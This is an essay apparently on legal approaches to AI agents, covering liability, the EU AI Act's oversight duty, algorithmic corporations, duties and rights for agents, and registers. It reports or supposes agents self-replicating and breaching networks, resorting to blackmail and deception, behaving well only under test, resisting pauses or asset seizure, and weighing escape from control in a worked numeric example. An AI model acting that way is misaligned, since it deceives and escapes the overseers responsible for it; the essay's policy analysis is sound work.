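A firm that is easy to find may still argue that it couldn't have foreseen what its agent did. *Law at the Speed of AI* answers this argument well for accidents. Liability for negligence generally depends on whether a person could have foreseen the kind of harm, regardless of exactly how it happened. There are now enough published cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions that a business ought to expect more such cases. On this reasoning, an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk that its user should guard against.

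California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case may show how much courts expect of developers.

### Finding who is behind an agent

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a man in 2030 who lets his AI assistant improve his slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out a group of small open-source agents to examine nearby networks and exchange data with an outside mapping service. Three months later, two FBI agents tell the man that his house has been using a defence contractor's network. According to the records, an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the connection,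 but nobody admits to running it, and the small agents no longer exist.

The factors in UNCITRAL's guide help a court decide which of several known people used a system. They are much less useful when the court has only a name that any program could have given itself.

Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI agent's act and a responsible human "thin" identity. They expect users and developers to resist creating this link, because anyone who might be liable would rather be hard to trace. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a false company. According to Anthropic research cited in *Law at the Speed of AI*, AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

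"Thick" identity means sorting AI agents into lasting units that each have their own goals, so that a court can penalise the right one. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed whenever either does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, a court has to punish both, or one will take the blame while the other keeps the profits. Similarly, two copies of the same model may pursue rival goals, and agents from different companies may work as a team.

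Arbel and colleagues want to penalise the agents themselves because even a careful user can't prevent every harm. They argue that if a Wal-Mart employee went on a killing spree, it would be perverse to hold only Wal-Mart responsible, since the employee could have prevented the deaths by not killing anyone. But AI developers, unlike employers, can retrain a model's motives and test copies of it many times before release, though imperfectly, so penalties for developers could achieve more than penalties for employers do.

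### The EU's duty of human oversight

Regulation can require supervision even where liability gives no reason for it. The EU's AI Act, which dates from 2024, does this in article 14, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. These are mainly safety components of regulated products, and systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as hiring and consumer credit. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people who do so must be able to:

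- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- halt the system in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar

Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve individual decisions. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for purposes such as policing.

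The duty of oversight can therefore apply to the same transaction as a validity rule without conflicting with it. Suppose a bank decides on loans with an AI system that its staff cannot override. Regulators could fine the company that supplied the system, but article 14 does not cancel the loans, whose validity would depend on national contract law.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to cover most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in July an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed this to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards to show companies how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a guide to the timetable, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published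 one standard, on quality management.

The amendments also exempt many older systems. A system on the market before the new dates must comply only if its design later changes significantly, and the European Union lets companies keep selling new units of the same system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An AI agent whose developer often replaces the underlying model could lose the exemption sooner than an ordinary product, if regulators treat the replacement as a significant design change.

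Even in 2028, article 14 is unlikely to cover a program that buys paper. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system isn't high-risk under Annex III unless its intended purpose matches one of the listed uses, which don't include buying office supplies. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act has no separate category for AI agents, which face these duties only if they count as high-risk. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. A paper firm in the EU would still have a duty to support the AI literacy of staff who work with its agent, but wouldn't have to ensure they reached any particular level.

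For the agents it does cover, article 14 may require a "safe state" that nobody can provide. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, point out that an agent that places orders may do things that nobody can undo, so it has no obvious safe state to return to. If someone at the paper firm had stopped the agent a minute after the supplier accepted its order, the firm would still have owed $60,000. Gardhouse and Oueslati also think article 14 relies too heavily on human attention, and would put more weight on automatic logs and software that detects unusual behaviour.

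*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) goes further and concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. It advises providers to first list every action the agent can take in the outside world. If this conclusion is right, it may be illegal to sell some agents in the EU even though the contracts they make are valid.

### Giving AI agents a company

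Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both identity problems with the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name.

Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and no act would legally count as the A-corp's without it. The owners would give the certificate to a managing agent, which could pass on limited permissions, such as permission to buy up to $5,000 of paper. A supplier that received an order with a certificate could trace the order to the A-corp and then to its owners. The owners would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, and the A-corp could have to pay damages from its own assets.

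Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop without further rules. An AI agent needs money and computing power whatever its goals. An agent in charge of an A-corp would risk losing both if it shared control with agents that had different goals, so it would choose its partners carefully. A-corps that chose badly would eventually run out of money, and the survivors would each have fairly consistent goals. A fine would therefore affect the agents best able to prevent the next offence.

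This is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist. Arbel and colleagues offer as evidence an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour when the legal penalties change. The simulation supports the idea that AI agents respond to incentives, but it doesn't show that competition would sort them into groups with shared goals.

The A-corp could also weaken people's incentive to supervise the agent. At present, the paper firm owes the full $60,000. If an A-corp had the usual limited liability, its owners would risk only what they had invested, so they would have less to lose from leaving the agent unsupervised. Minimum capital or compulsory insurance could reduce this problem, but the law would have to set the amount high enough.

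The larger danger is that an AI agent with assets may resist attempts to take them away, yet a fine deters an agent only if it has something it wants to keep. Arbel and colleagues recognise two related objections. An AI system might behave well only until it is powerful enough to stop, which is known as the "treacherous turn", and humans might gradually lose influence to rich AI-run companies.

LoPucki feared that companies run by software would move to whichever state regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could deny access to American markets and computing power to those that don't follow the rules. Governments would need some form of compulsion anyway, because users who prefer to be hard to trace won't choose to use an A-corp.

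### Duties without rights

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, explains that developers would have to build agents that refuse illegal instructions, even when obeying would help their users. The aim is to prevent "AI henchmen" that would serve their users even when the task was illegal. Agents would need a certificate before being deployed for the riskiest uses, especially in government. Violations would be handled through lawsuits and penalties.

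O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest rules that would void some contracts that AI agents bring about, which would partly reverse the effect of the validity rules. If contracts made by uncertified agents were void, the paper supplier would have a reason to ask whether its customer's agent had a certificate. But a firm that had used an uncertified agent could then escape a bad deal because of its own violation, unless only the other side could rely on the rule.

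A duty also needs something to enforce it against. Hernandez Delgado finds a model in Spain, where investment funds and the joint owners of an apartment building can form "entities without legal personhood". These have tax numbers and separate assets, and authorities can fine them. An AI agent could have a similar fund, perhaps of prepaid computing time, with its developer as legal representative. British unit trusts similarly hold separate assets under a manager whom the financial regulator supervises.

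The comparison shows that the law could create such a fund, but it also makes "duties without rights" harder to maintain, because a separate fund and a place in court are both on Kurki's list of the incidents of personhood. In Spain and Britain, these arrangements serve human investors and owners, so someone always wants the money looked after.

Hernandez Delgado's main doubt is technical. She warns of "performative compliance", in which an AI agent obeys the law during tests and breaks it when supervision weakens. In experiments by Anthropic, AI agents resorted to blackmail and deception, often despite explicit prohibitions. The instruction to follow the law is also ambiguous. An agent that follows only the wording may look for loopholes, while one that follows the purpose has to make the kind of value judgments that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid. Hernandez Delgado would add tests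 to catch agents that behave differently when nobody is watching, and would continue to monitor agents after release.

It is also unclear what an AI agent would gain by complying. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has drafted a proposal to reward the agent without giving it enforceable rights. A trusted human would make a contract under which the other side pays for good performance, and would separately promise the agent to use the payment as the agent wished. The human could enforce the contract. Because the agent couldn't enforce the promise, the arrangement would work only as long as it trusted the human.

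### Rights as a reason to cooperate

Salib and Goldstein argue for giving AI systems enforceable rights to make contracts, own property and sue. Their main reason is human safety. A capable AI system without rights gains little from cooperating with people, who can switch it off or take whatever it earns. If it could keep what it earned from trade, it would have a reason to go on trading peacefully.

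Some invented numbers show how the argument works and where it could fail. Suppose an AI system values escape from human control at 100 and a failed attempt at zero, and has a 10% chance of success. An attempt has an expected value of 10. If cooperation without rights is worth only 5, the system does better by trying to escape. If contracts and property raise the value of cooperation to 20, it does better by cooperating. But if the system's wealth also raises its chance of escape to 30%, an attempt is worth 30, and the system again does better by trying to escape. Rights improve safety only if they make cooperation more valuable without making resistance too likely to succeed.

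The argument also requires a system that has fairly stable goals, makes long-term plans and believes that people will respect its rights. A legislature could later repeal those rights, and an AI system that expected this might act before the repeal.

Wulf Kaal, also a law professor, relies on reputation instead of property. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), an AI agent with a good record has something to lose by misbehaving. It may also do better to accept a temporary pause than to resist one, provided it keeps its record and most of what it wants can wait. An indefinite pause or a serious risk that someone will wrongly destroy the record weakens this incentive and can even reverse it, so Kaal thinks it matters who can prevent wrongful destruction. But protecting the record from the agent's own user would give the agent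 an interest that the user couldn't simply override, which is a small step towards a right.

### Limits, registers and records

Other proposals would not change the legal status of software. A legislature could require a human to confirm any automated purchase above a certain amount, or require businesses to set spending limits that their agents can't change. Either rule could have stopped the paper order. But with a $10,000 threshold, an agent could split the order into ten purchases of 500 boxes, each costing $6,000. A limit on total spending per day or per supplier would be harder to avoid.

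Confirmation also depends on the person paying attention, and someone who approves hundreds of orders a day will soon stop reading them. The people who supervised an AI agent in Tang and colleagues' study still missed some of the manipulative designs. A hard spending limit works even when nobody is watching, but it protects only money. It wouldn't stop an agent from giving away a customer's data or damaging a stranger's computer.

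Records help after something has gone wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum describes action logs that show what an AI agent did, when and why. Either side could use them as evidence in a dispute over whether a customer had authorised a purchase. Whoever keeps the log has an interest in the outcome, though, so a copy kept by an independent party would be more convincing.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a public register that links every AI agent to at least one identified legal person. Existing technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. Each agent would also carry machine-readable legal terms, and software would check each act against those terms and the relevant law before letting it proceed. Cancelling the agent's authority would act as a "legal kill switch".

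The register would have saved the FBI a lot of work in the home-network case if the software agents had been listed on it. But people who plan to commit crimes are the least likely to register their agents, and *Law at the Speed of AI* lists participants outside the system among its limits. Automatic checks also suit some rules better than others, since software can check whether an order exceeds $5,000 more easily than whether a seller has acted in good faith. Cancelling an agent's authority prevents further orders but doesn't undo those already placed.

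The American Arbitration Association is helping to develop a more modest tool, the Legal Context Protocol. The association's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, describes it in the association's podcast episode *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*. A seller would publish its terms at a known location, where a buyer's AI agent could find and verify them. The system would then link a digital fingerprint of the terms to the payment, so either side could later prove which terms applied.

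This would help in a dispute about refunds or delivery dates, but it wouldn't have resolved the dispute about the paper, which concerns how much the agent was authorized to buy. The American Arbitration Association acknowledges that the protocol doesn't solve problems of authority.

Some legislators would ban AI personhood, as several American states already do. A ban prevents companies from shifting responsibility to software and software from acquiring property that it might try to defend. But it does not help identify the owner of an anonymous agent or give anyone a new reason to supervise one. A broad ban might also prevent regulators from testing something like the A-corp.

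### The case for leaving it to the courts

A legislature could also change nothing and let courts apply existing law. Judges can look at what a firm told an agent, what the supplier knew and who lost money, while legislators have to guess what future agents will be like. The EU, for example, wrote article 14 of the AI Act before today's agents existed, then postponed it because the supporting standards weren't ready. Even *Law at the Speed of AI*, which calls for urgent legislation, acknowledges that governance tools are changing so quickly that any description of them will soon be out of date.

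Courts can also treat similar technology differently when the facts differ, for example by holding the paper firm to its order but releasing a consumer whose agent was misled by a deceptive website. If a judge gets a case wrong, a later court can correct the mistake. A new legal status would be much harder to withdraw once AI-run entities owned property and had creditors.

The main weakness of this approach is delay. In *Quoine*, about three years passed between the trades and the final judgment. An AI agent with the same fault could make many more contracts in that time. Some questions may never reach judgment because the parties settle, as in the Internet Archive case. A court can also do little until somebody finds a defendant. Judges can decide who should pay for the paper, but they can't create a register of AI agents or require every agent to carry identification.

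### Comparing the proposals

| Approach | Does it identify a responsible person? | Can anyone stop or undo the act? | Who pays? | Does it give software interests to defend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts applying existing law | Only if the evidence allows | Sometimes, afterwards | Usually the user | No |
| Article 14 | Not directly | Staff can stop the system, but may be unable to undo a completed act | Other law decides | No |
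| Confirmation and spending limits | No | Yes, beforehand | The user, though losses should be smaller | No |
| Register with automatic checks | Yes, for registered agents | Yes, beforehand | Probably the registered person | No |
| Legal Context Protocol | No | No | Other law decides | No |
| Ban on personhood | No | No | People and companies | No |
| A-corp | Yes, if the ownership records are accurate | Limits on the certificate can prevent some acts | The A-corp, and sometimes its owners | Yes, the A-corp's assets |
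| Duties without rights | Yes, if each agent has a legal representative | Good design may prevent the act, and a court may treat a contract as void | A separate fund, the developer or the user | Possibly, if the agent has a fund |
| Contract and property rights | Not necessarily a human | Harder, because the AI system could object | The AI system, from its own property | Yes |

Identifying a responsible person and limiting what an agent can do don't require a new legal status. For ordinary trade, a register and strict spending limits would bring most of the practical benefits of the A-corp without giving software assets or rights to defend. If registration also required insurance, victims could collect from an insurer. The proposals that give software assets or rights make more sense if AI agents often cause serious harm that no user or developer could reasonably have prevented. Even then,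 a compensation fund might compensate victims just as well, although it wouldn't deter the agents.

A register still needs some way to make businesses use it. American states' rules for companies from other states offer a model. A company that does business in a state without registering there generally can't sue in that state's courts until it registers, but its contracts remain valid and others can enforce them. A legislature could apply the same rule to businesses that use unregistered AI agents. If the paper firm hadn't registered its agent, the supplier could still claim its $60,000, but the firm couldn't sue over late delivery or damaged boxes until it put its name on the register.
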